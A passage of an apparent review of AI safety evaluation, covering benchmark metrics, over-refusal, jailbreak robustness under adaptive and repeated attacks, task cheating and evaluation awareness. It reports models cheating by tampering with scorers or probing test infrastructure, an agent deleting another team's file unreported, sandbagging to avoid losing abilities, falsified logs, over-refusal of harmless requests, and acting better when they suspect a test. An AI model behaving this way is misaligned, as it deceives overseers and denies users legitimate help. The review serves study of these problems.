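F1 = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so *p* is 0.527 and the program scores 0.690. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

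F1 can also hide large differences between models. OpenAI's o3-mini recognised 97% of the safe records as safe but missed many of the unsafe ones, and its F1 was 0.702. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B labelled almost everything unsafe and recognised only 4% of the safe records, yet its other results imply an F1 of about 0.70 as well. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, separates the two clearly, at 0.76 for o3-mini and 0.52 for Llama. Llama's score is close to the 0.50 of the program that always answers "unsafe".

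The flaw is worse in a test with few safe records. If 90% of the records were unsafe, the same program would score 0.95, and a leaderboard of models that behaved the same way would look saturated.

R-Judge's apparent correlation with ability also depends on the metric. Across 20 models, F1 had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, while specificity, the share of safe records judged safe, had a correlation of only 0.16, although both metrics were calculated from the same answers. Wang and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.85 for specificity in their first nine models, which shows how unstable these correlations are in small groups.

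### Four benchmarks and one ranking

Eighteen models completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, and their safety rankings differed greatly across the three benchmarks. A developer who uses a single safety score to choose a model for an agent may therefore choose a different model depending on which benchmark the score comes from.

| Model | R-Judge (specificity) | InjecAgent (attacks resisted) | AgentHarm (harmful work not completed) |
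|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Llama 3.1 8B came first on AgentHarm and last on R-Judge. It may have done well on AgentHarm partly because it is weak, since a model that attempts a harmful task and fails gets the same credit as one that refuses. Its InjecAgent result is also hard to interpret, because only 116 of its 300 outputs were valid. Its score would be 74% if every invalid output counted as resisting the attack, and 12% if none did.

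The disagreement probably doesn't come from luck in which questions were chosen, because the rankings barely changed when the team resampled the questions. Recognising danger in a record, ignoring a planted instruction and declining a harmful job are different behaviours, and a model can be good at one and bad at another, so the disagreement doesn't make any of the benchmarks invalid. A score is valid only for a particular use, and none of these scores alone is a valid measure of an agent's safety in general.

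Across 18 models, the ability to recognise safe records had almost no correlation with performance on AgentHarm (+0.02). An early version of the analysis, with only seven models, found a correlation of −0.64, which seemed to suggest a trade-off between sound judgement and refusing harmful work. When Wang and colleagues drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Many comparisons of safety scores use seven or fewer models, so apparent trade-offs in them deserve suspicion.

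The audit also found some evidence in favour of AgentHarm. After adjustment for general knowledge, its scores correlated at 0.72 across 19 models with scores on a separate test of disguised harmful requests. Both tests measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, so their scores should correlate if AgentHarm is a good measure of compliance. The correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios was only 0.13. AgentHarm therefore has some support as a test of compliance, but little as a test of whether a model will misbehave on its own initiative.

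These correlations are much less certain than the result about F1, which is arithmetic. The 95% interval for the 0.72 correlation runs from 0.17 to 0.97, and it assumes that the two models without usable AgentHarm results wouldn't change the result. Each model ran once on each test, and only five completed AgentDojo. MMLU and GPQA measure knowledge, so adjusting for them doesn't remove differences in planning and tool use. Wang and colleagues planned later stages of the analysis after seeing earlier results, and they describe all of it as exploratory. None of their outside tests measures harm in real use.

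### Over-refusal

In the first section's example, a chatbot received four requests for help getting into other people's accounts. A chatbot that answered every message with "I can't help with that" would have passed all twenty trials, but it would also have turned away someone locked out of their own account.

XSTest measures over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, using prompts that look dangerous but aren't. It also includes harmful prompts. When Wang and colleagues ran XSTest, every model refused between 83% and 100% of the harmful prompts. Claude 3 Haiku refused 60% of the harmless ones, o3-mini refused 30%, and the other models refused between 0% and 15%. The harmful prompts, which Stewart and colleagues had found saturated in HELM Safety, hardly distinguished the models, but the harmless prompts still showed large differences.

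*DeepSight* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer group of models on XSTest. ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 Flash accepted every harmless request but refused only 36% of the harmful ones. InternLM3 8B refused 81% of the harmful requests but was less willing than other models to answer harmless ones. The strongest models did well on both, so developers don't have to trade one for the other. In tests with pictures, some models refused ordinary cooking questions because they associated kitchen utensils with danger.

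A test that scores only refusals of harmful requests can't distinguish better judgement from greater caution. Either can raise the score, but only greater caution makes the model refuse more harmless requests. Testers can also measure how often the model answers harmless requests, then average the two rates. A model that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing would both score 50%, so neither extreme is rewarded. But the average treats refusing a cooking question as an error equal to answering a request for a weapon. Publishing both rates lets readers decide how to weigh the two errors.

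Over-refusal can be dangerous too. If someone asks how to keep a suicidal friend safe overnight and the chatbot refuses to discuss suicide, the friend could die as a result. A test that counts every refusal as safe would score this refusal as a pass.

### Narrow tests with broad names

Zhang and colleagues also gave 14 models nine tests of more severe risks. Two were close to saturation, with average scores of 96.7% on AIRD, which concerns AI systems that carry out AI research, and 95.0% on EvalFaking, which concerns models that behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The average was 46.0% on Mask, a test of honesty, and 18.8% on Manipulation.

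| Model | AIRD | EvalFaking | Mask | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.67 | 96.81 | 75.16 | 4.44 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.00 | 98.72 | 52.40 | 23.33 |
| GPT-4o | 100.00 | 96.17 | 42.68 | 33.33 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.67 | 98.40 | 35.65 | 27.78 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 95.33 | 98.08 | 63.91 | 1.11 |

The five best models on AIRD scored within 0.7 points of one another, while the five best on Mask were spread over 30 points. Anyone who saw only the first two columns would conclude that these models were equally safe and nearly perfect. The five best models on Manipulation scored between 30% and 33%, so its top scores had stagnated, but the benchmark still distinguished these models from ones that scored almost nothing.

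The near-saturated scores could mean that current training methods deal effectively with those risks, as Zhang and colleagues interpret them, or that the tests were too easy. The Manipulation results are also hard to interpret because *DeepSight* describes a high score sometimes as resistance to manipulation and sometimes as reluctance to manipulate others. A model that is easily manipulated needs a different remedy from one that manipulates others, and a reader can't tell from the score which problem a model has.

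A high average score can hide a severe weakness. Kimi K2 Thinking had the highest average over the nine tests (74.93%) but tied for the lowest score on Manipulation. In an equal-weight average, strong results on some tests can offset a poor result on another, and saturated tests add nearly the same amount to every model's total. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting ability, robust behaviour and what the company discloses separately rather than as one safety score.

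Many safety tests can share the same gaps. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 cover only known risks with triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed list of hostile prompts. In 143, each test is a single isolated exchange, which excludes harms that build up over a conversation. Only 72 state explicitly which risks they cover.

### Weighing failures by severity

Most safety scores also treat every failure as equally bad. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. The review recommends borrowing a calculation from safety engineering:

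expected harm = failure rate × prevalence × severity

Prevalence is how often the situation comes up in use, and severity is how much harm one failure does.

Suppose two models are tested on 500 requests for insults and 500 requests to locate a person hiding from a violent ex-partner. Each model fails ten times, so both score 99%. Model A fails only on requests for insults, and model B only on requests to locate the victim. In real use, each million requests includes 10,000 for insults and 100 to locate a victim. The tester judges that helping to locate a victim once does 1,000 times as much harm as writing one insult.

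| | Failure rate | Requests per million | Severity | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, insults | 2% | 10,000 | 1 | 200 |
| Model B, locating a victim | 2% | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Model B's expected harm is ten times model A's, although model B fails only twice per million requests and model A fails 200 times. This result depends on the severity weight. With a weight of 50, model B's expected harm drops to 100 and it becomes the safer model. The result is also uncertain because model A was tested on only 500 of the more serious requests. It had no failures on them, but by the rule of three its failure rate could still be as high as 0.6%, which would add 600 to its expected harm.

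Yu and colleagues tried the first half of this calculation on real data. Claude 3 Sonnet refused 82.6% of the sexual requests and 84.7% of the violent or extremist ones in AIR-Bench, so the two categories looked about equally risky. In WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, 5.93% of messages were sexual and 0.79% were violent or extremist. Multiplying each category's failure rate by its prevalence gives about 1.0% for sexual requests and 0.12% for violent or extremist ones, a more than eightfold difference. WildChat's users aren't typical of all chatbot users, so only the rough size of the gap is informative.

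Severity is harder to quantify. For copyright, the team estimated that a platform with 1,000 daily users might pay around $10,000 a year in damages. They multiplied a model's failure rate by estimates of how often people make requests that could violate copyright, how often a violation leads to a lawsuit, and the typical court award, which is about $32,000. But awards range from hundreds of dollars to millions, and expected harm depends on the average award, which a few enormous cases can pull far above the typical one. If the logarithms of the awards follow a bell curve, the average is about 13 times the typical award, and the estimate rises to well over $100,000 a year. The same problem would be much worse for catastrophic risks, where nearly all the expected harm may come from events that have never happened.

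Some safety researchers reject such calculations for AI because failures arise from interactions among people, software and institutions, and multiplying a few rates can give false assurance. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear power and aviation face the same difficulty, yet engineers there use rough estimates to find the largest risks, then add safety margins and qualitative analysis. This justifies using rough estimates to compare risks that differ by a factor of ten or more, but not to choose between two models whose estimates are close.

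Someone also has to choose how much weight to give each harm. In a study that Yu and colleagues discuss, men rated the same chatbot replies as less toxic than women did. A benchmark that settles such disagreements by majority vote can assign a low severity to a harm that mainly affects a minority.

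## Fixed attack sets and attackers who adapt

The third premise in the case for release is that a model's good results still hold when people try to break its safeguards. Testers check this with jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to give help that its safeguards should prevent. The easiest check is to apply each jailbreak on a known list to a set of harmful requests and count how often the model complies. Scores on such lists improve quickly, and a model can refuse close to 100% of the requests while remaining fairly easy for a determined person to misuse.

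### Why resistance to known attacks saturates

Once an attack is public, a developer can generate thousands of examples of it, train the model or its filters to catch them, and rerun the test. Anthropic described this cycle in its 2024 plans for stronger safeguards. It would regularly update its classifiers, the smaller models that screen users' messages and the main model's output, with attacks found by its own testers and by outsiders, and would retrain them rapidly when someone found a new jailbreak. This is good security practice, because many people who want to misuse a model will copy an attack they have read about. But developers have had the longest time to fix the attacks on a well-known list, so the list becomes a worse and worse sample of what an attacker might try.

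A fixed list of attacks also runs in the same order however the model responds, whereas a human attacker who gets a refusal changes approach, keeps whatever came closer to working, and tries again.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, covers four families of automated attack, some fixed and some adaptive, run on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. An earlier version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), reports that fixed disguises almost never worked on Opus 4.8 or Fable 5, so a test limited to them would have rated both models nearly perfect. Adaptive attacks, which revise each attempt based on the last reply, accounted for most of the successes, and the strongest worked against Opus 4.8 on more than a tenth of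 the requests.

The measured size of the remaining weakness depends partly on the grader. In the earlier version, a break counted if at least two of three judge models agreed it was one, while the later version required at least four of five.

### Eighteen models under five attacks

*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on six kinds of harmful content, such as invasions of privacy and help with crime. It sent each request directly, then again with each of five standard jailbreak methods. The published percentages imply about 300 direct requests and 1,500 ones using a jailbreak per model.

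| Model | Failure rate, direct requests | Failure rate, five attack methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.00% | 0.07% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.00% | 0.27% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.33% | 0.73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.33% | 1.73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00% | 4.33% |
| Qwen3 Max | 0.33% | 11.07% |
| Kimi K2 | 1.33% | 18.00% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.33% | 30.47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.33% | 33.07% |
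| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 11.67% | 45.33% |

Without an attack, 17 of the 18 models failed less than 5% of the time, and nine failed less than 1% of the time. Under attack, those nine had failure rates from 0.07% to 11.07%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B both had perfect scores on direct requests, but the attacks worked about once on the Claude model and 65 times on the Llama model. Five models, the first four in the table and the older Claude 3.5 Haiku, stayed below 2% under attack.

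Attacks also separated models that had tied at much higher failure rates. Each model failed on about a quarter of direct requests on scientific topics such as chemistry and pharmacy. When the researchers added jailbreaks, the Claude models kept low failure rates, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale rose above 50%.

Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, failed less often on the disguised content requests than on the direct ones. Tong and colleagues treat the Claude models' results as a sign of a deeper defence. A simpler explanation is that the disguises are so familiar that they make a request look more suspicious. In that case an attacker would drop the disguise, and Sonnet's 2% failure rate on direct requests would be the better guide to its weakness.

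The same doubt applies to progress between versions. Kimi's failure rate under attack fell from 18% to 0.73% in one generation, and Gemini Flash's fell from 33% to 1.73%. The newer models may be much harder to misuse, or their developers may have trained them against these five methods. Tong and colleagues say that developers have built the best-known risks into their training data and filters, and that many defences still react to surface wording. The leading models' failure rates are all within two percentage points of zero, so this set of attacks is also close to saturation, and the next generation of models will probably tie on it.

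### The effect of repeated attempts

Attackers can also just keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A 1% chance per attempt becomes 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, over 100 attempts.

| Chance per attempt | Within 1 attempt | Within 100 attempts | Within 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
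| 1% | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

On single attempts, these three models would score 99%, 99.9% and 99.99%, which most readers would call a tie. Counting whether an attack succeeds within 100 attempts separates the first model from the second by more than 50 points, and 10,000 attempts are enough to separate the second from the third. Testers can therefore keep the measure from saturating by raising *k* as models improve. If they raise it too far, every model fails and the test again can't distinguish between them.

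Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, publishes the chance for each of 54 models that a single attempt to get help with chemical or biological weapons succeeds. On the chemical test, the figure is 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. By the formula, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding after about 12 attempts on Neon or about 49 on Astra. Someone could make either number of attempts in an afternoon, though a developer may notice and ban an account that keeps asking.

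Real attempts aren't independent, so these are only rough guides. Repeated attempts add little if they all fail for the same reason. If one attack in 100 always works on a model and the other 99 never do, the average chance per attempt is 1%, but someone who picks one attack at random and repeats it 100 times also has only a 1% chance of success. Learning from failures makes repeated attempts more effective. An attacker whose first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, and whose chance is multiplied by 1.05 after every failure, has a 93% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts. Without learning, the chance would be 10%.

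Gray Swan's public attack competitions, which it calls the Arena, show how inaccurate the formula can be. In one set of results, covering 26 models, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and 2.8% of the messages produced a break. If every message had a 2.8% chance, anyone who sent 1,200 would have been practically certain to succeed, but only 1,179 people (26%) did. Those who succeeded averaged 133 breaks each. Some of the others probably sent only a few messages, but differences in skill and the reuse of working attacks must also explain part of the gap. To learn the chance of a break within 100 attempts, a tester has to let people make 100 attempts, because that chance can't be calculated from a one-attempt rate.

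The tracker uses attacks from these competitions that recently worked on real models, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private, which should slow saturation. Rankings depend on the type of attack. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest against hostile instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers, so it has an interest in good relations with some of the companies it ranks.

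### Expert hours

The time that skilled people need to find a break is another measure with no fixed ceiling. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting round a model's safety rules. For some kinds of malicious request, finding one took 40 times as much expert effort in the later model as in the earlier one. The government's press release on the findings, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours.

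The Institute found weaknesses in every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail scale showed no change. The later model's safeguards took many more hours to break, but an attacker willing to spend a day on them could still succeed.

The hours needed to break a safeguard depend on the testers as well as the model, so a team with more experience or better tools will report a shorter time for the same safeguards. If the team finds nothing, the result is only a lower limit. By the rule of three, even 300 hours without a break are compatible with a rate of one break per 100 hours. Defences with near-zero reported rates of successful attack have later failed against adaptive testers. The AI Security Institute broke one that had been fully broken only once in over 3,700 hours of human attempts.

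Automation makes human hours an even weaker guide. Anthropic runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and had set a goal of building an automated testing system that could outperform the hundreds of participants combined. It wanted to prepare for attackers more sophisticated than those it could imitate, including state-sponsored teams. In October 2026, the company announced that it had met the goal. It had compared the system with the bounties it ran between April and September on the classifiers that guard against biological weapons. Across the 24 pairings of eight questions with three generations of classifier, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. The system took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks or months.

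This is strong evidence that testing has improved, but much weaker evidence about the classifiers. Anthropic compared the two groups of findings with each other, but didn't publish how serious any of the breaks were or whether the newest classifiers held out better than the oldest. Anthropic also judged its own system's findings. The time saved is less clear than it looks, because a bounty's weeks are calendar time, not hours of work. Still, a developer that reports that its bounty found nothing for two months should now expect to be asked what an automated attacker would have found in two days.

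### The severity of the worst break

Breaks differ in severity. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, distinguishes a single toxic reply from a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that lets a user get accurate help with every step of a harmful process. Ten testers might each get one isolated question about a pathogen past a filter, while an eleventh finds a method that works for every question. A model with only the eleventh break would have fewer breaks than a model with the other ten, even though its safeguards are worse.

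An earlier Anthropic contest ranked its results in this way. Participants had to get a protected chatbot to answer questions at eight levels. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people had more than 300,000 exchanges with the chatbot, and four teams shared $55,000. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, and another did so with a nearly universal one. The other two needed several separate jailbreaks. An overall success rate would have hidden this difference in how widely each jailbreak worked, which is what matters to anyone planning a weapon.

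Severity is harder to grade in cybersecurity. Anthropic notes that many high-risk hacking activities are also everyday work for security professionals, and that the difference is who is doing the work and with whose permission. A grader who sees only the model's reply therefore can't tell whether it is a serious break or ordinary help.

### Cheating when nobody attacks

A model can also look on its own for ways around a rule, so tests of cheating have the same weakness as lists of attacks. Tong and colleagues gave 22 models impossible tasks that a model can pass only by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Every model cheated less than 2% of the time, so the test looks saturated.

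Gray Swan's tracker, which tests 20 models in 25 scenarios, shows very different results. Its definition of cheating includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
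|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. The large differences are convincing, but the order among the leaders is less certain because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. These models are newer than the ones Tong and colleagues tested, so the two sets of results don't directly contradict each other, but they show that near-zero cheating on one kind of task isn't a general property of current models.

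Cheating seems to be common on hacking tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that all five models in a test by the AI Security Institute had cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit of each of 1,518 runs by 22 models. When models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1% of the passes involved it, and the average score fell from 41.5% to 26.1% when only honest solutions counted. Earlier audits of hacking tests had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful runs. The audits covered different models and counted cheating in different ways, but part of the gap probably comes from how thoroughly the auditors looked.

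Kouremetis also tried telling the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs. But for four models an instruction made cheating more frequent, and some of the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure. A test that checked only for web searches would have shown a larger drop in cheating than actually occurred.

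### What a real gain in robustness looks like

Attackers improve along with models, so last year's results aren't directly comparable with this year's. Suppose testers needed two hours to break a model last year and need two hours to break its successor now. If the same testers, with today's tools, can break the old model in 20 minutes, the safeguards have become six times better and the attackers have improved by the same factor, which is why the time hasn't changed. A new model can also last longer without being more robust, only because the experienced testers have moved to another company.

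The remedy is to attack the old and new models in the same period, with the same people, tools and budget, and with attacks that the developer hasn't trained against. If the new model is safer, there should be fewer breaks within *k* attempts, for every *k* up to the most that attackers can make. The first break should take longer, and the worst break should reveal less, without the model refusing harmless requests more often. Anthropic's comparison already has most of this design, with the same eight questions put to three generations of classifier. Results broken down by generation would show whether the defences are improving.

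Even a well-measured gain covers only the kinds of request the testers chose. Bounties and competitions steer people towards whatever earns a prize. None of these measures shows how many people will attack a model in use or how long they will persist. A 40-fold increase in the effort an attack requires may stop nearly everyone who tries out of curiosity but add only a few days of work for a well-funded group.

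## Models that recognise they are being tested

The fourth premise in the case for release is that a model's behaviour in tests is representative of its behaviour in use. Test scenarios often contain clues that they are tests, such as an invented company or a password file in plain view, and current models notice many of them. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. If an aware model behaves better in tests than in use, a near-perfect score overstates its safety.

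### Recognising a test, mentioning it and acting on it

Suppose a model is asked, as in the first section, to help someone get past the login code on a sister's account while she is asleep. The model may register internally that this looks like a test item. It may say so in its reasoning, the text that many models write before they reply. It may refuse for that reason, although it would have helped a real user. A model can also recognise a test and behave as it would have anyway, or change its behaviour without mentioning the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes a less obvious case, in which shallow formatting cues change a model's replies although the model has no general internal representation of the difference between tests and real use.

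Only a change in behaviour biases a score. The paper measures that change with what it calls the safety validity gap:

SVG = |*S₁* − *S₂*|

*S₁* and *S₂* are a model's scores on two sets of prompts that ask for the same things, one of which looks more like a test. The gap is the absolute difference between the scores. If the model refuses 95% of the harmful requests that look like a test and 80% of the matching requests that look real, the gap is 15 points. To check the method, the researchers also measure the gap on harmless prompts, where it should be close to zero. Because the gap is an absolute value, a model that behaves 15 points worse in tests than in use would get the same result. Anyone deciding on a release needs to know the direction of the difference, because it shows whether the test overstates the model's safety.

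### How researchers measure awareness

The simplest way to check whether a model can recognise a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether the transcript came from a test or from real use. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that leading models do much better than chance at this. But the question raises the possibility of a test, so a right answer doesn't show that the model would have considered that possibility unprompted.

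Researchers can instead read the model's reasoning, usually with the help of another model, and count how often it mentions a possible test unprompted. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control robots, found suspicion of a test in 19% of hazardous episodes with a single exchange and 6% of those where the model acted step by step and saw the results. A classifier from a different model family gave similar rates, so the counting seems reliable. The method is limited to reasoning that developers let outsiders see. Only summaries were available for Claude Fable 5.2, and they contained no sign of test awareness. The GPT models returned their reasoning too rarely for any firm conclusion.

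Even a model's full reasoning can be hard to interpret. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied OpenAI's o3 at different points in its training. The model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be checking its work, and the researchers found these terms only after reading extensively by hand. In some scenarios, it wrote so much about rewards and hidden checks that they struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested. They therefore also counted "metagaming", a broader category that covers any reasoning about feedback or oversight from outside the scenario's story. For example, a model that follows a rule because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, whether or not it suspects a test.

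Researchers can detect awareness that a model never puts into words by training a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity to distinguish test-like inputs from ordinary ones. A positive reading shows that the information is present in the model, but not that it affects what the model does. The probe may also have learned to recognise something else that the test-like examples had in common, such as their layout.

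To find out whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers alter that awareness. In steering, they strengthen or weaken a pattern of internal activity linked to that awareness while the model runs, then compare its actions. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites steering experiments that changed how often models complied with harmful requests. However, the same pattern may also affect other processes in the model, so the change in behaviour may have a different cause.

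### Rates in recent models

The rates below come from two kinds of measurement. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, measures the share of samples in which a model mentions that it may be in a test. For the o3 figures, OpenAI and Apollo counted only remarks about tests of alignment. Anthropic uses an investigator with access to the model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings link the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made.

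| Model | What the testers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mentions of a test | 1% to 2% |
| o3, early in capability training | Mentions of a test | 2% |
| o3, late in capability training | Mentions of a test | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5, a version saved during training | Mentions of a test | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Mentions of a test | 16% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal awareness tied to a choice | 32% |
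| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Internal awareness tied to a choice | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Internal awareness tied to a choice | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal awareness tied to a choice | 43% |

The first figure comes from a talk by Apollo's Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, and the two GPT figures come from the news site Forkast. The two 43% rates measure different things, so they don't show that GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.2 were equally aware of being tested.

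GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned tests much less often than the GPT-5.5 version did. It may have been less aware of being tested, or equally aware but less likely to say so. METR (2026) had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's full reasoning and still saw it reason substantially about the test environment. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz concludes from this that later Astra models will always be aware unless OpenAI changes course, which goes beyond the evidence. But testers can no longer assume that a leading model believes their scenarios are real.

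Anthropic's measure is more useful because it tries to count only the awareness that affected a choice. But that choice could be to refuse a harmful request, to comply with one, or to point out that the scenario looks artificial. On LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no indication of how much awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

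Models rarely reason this way in real use. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns from public use. These samples cover different models and a different measure from those in the table, but the difference in rates is large enough to suggest that models usually treat real work as real.

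### The anti-scheming study

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a study of training models not to scheme, which means to pursue hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. The training taught models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding what they had done. Covert actions became much rarer in the tests, but according to Hobbhahn the training also at least doubled the rate at which models mentioned that they might be in a test. Covert actions might therefore have become rarer because the models were more honest or because they were better at recognising when someone was checking.

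The researchers tested the second explanation by editing the models' reasoning, and found that awareness of being tested caused some of the good behaviour. When they deleted a model's remarks that it might be in a test and let it continue, covert actions became more frequent. They then inserted remarks of this kind, which the model had written elsewhere, into cases that had none, and covert actions became less frequent.

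Awareness of being tested didn't account for all of the models' good behaviour, since the edits only partly changed the rate of covert actions. Hobbhahn suggests that a model may weigh several considerations besides the test, and that deleting its visible remarks about the test may leave some awareness in place. If the second suggestion is right, the models' good behaviour depended on the test more than the experiment shows.

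To prevent awareness, the researchers also removed every example that mentioned a test from the early part of the training data, but the rate still rose during a short training run. For o3, much of the increase came before any safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% while OpenAI was training the model's general abilities, without using any scenarios about alignment. A plausible reason is that guessing how a task will be graded helps a model score well on almost any task.

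During the same period of training, awareness of being tested didn't always improve behaviour. While mentions of tests rose tenfold, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about the same in many of the alignment scenarios. In one of those scenarios, the model learns that a good result on a quiz will have an unwelcome consequence, such as the removal of its abilities, and can deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's later training raised metagaming in this scenario from 23.5% to 54.5% of samples, and misaligned actions from 1.7% to 10.8%.

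In another scenario, the model is under pressure to falsify a log containing values over a permitted limit. The later training cut misaligned actions in this scenario from 95.2% to 0.7%, and metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7%. A model that had improved as its developer hoped and one that had only learned not to mention the test would both produce these figures. When Schoen and Nitishinskaya published their results in March 2026, they were still working on a way to tell the two apart.

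### Anthropic's suppression experiments

Anthropic tried to reduce the model's awareness of being tested by changing its internal activity instead of editing its words. Its researchers looked for patterns of activity that had become much stronger in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during alignment training. Many responded to signs of fakery, including suspicious content, fiction and machine-written text. The researchers weakened some of these patterns and reran the behaviour tests.

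When the researchers weakened the pattern for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests much less and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn said in his talk that the results moved back towards those of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4. One would expect this if part of the newer model's improvement depended on recognising tests, though he added that some questions about cause and effect remained open.

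Suppressing the pattern may affect more than the model's awareness of tests. A model needs some sensitivity to suspicious content to notice a fraudulent email or a user's false cover story. If suppressing the pattern also reduces that sensitivity, the model may misbehave for reasons unrelated to tests, and it could behave better in ordinary use than the experiment suggests. Researchers can check for this by weakening the same pattern in conversations that the model already takes to be real. If it behaves worse there too, awareness of tests isn't the whole explanation.

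### Tests that make models look worse

OpenAI's most direct comparison of tests with real use found a bias in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied agents on long tasks in which they come across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and have to decide what to do. It compared each model's success rate in these tests with its success rate on real decisions that depended on a comparable distinction. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use.

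The gap might have nothing to do with awareness. Testers tend to write hard cases, and test decisions may still be harder than real ones even after careful matching. But the gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the test was for. This is weak evidence because there were only six models, so Hsu and Arnesen ran an experiment where they changed only what they told the model about the test.

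Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was checking made a large difference, whose direction depended on whether the statement was true. The consultancy SEIKOURI's commentary on the study, *AI Safety Scores Measure the Exam, Not the Agent*, gives the figures for GPT-6.1 Sol. The model succeeded 92% of the time when told that the test checked whether it respected warnings, and 18% of the time when told that the same test checked whether it resisted prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads).

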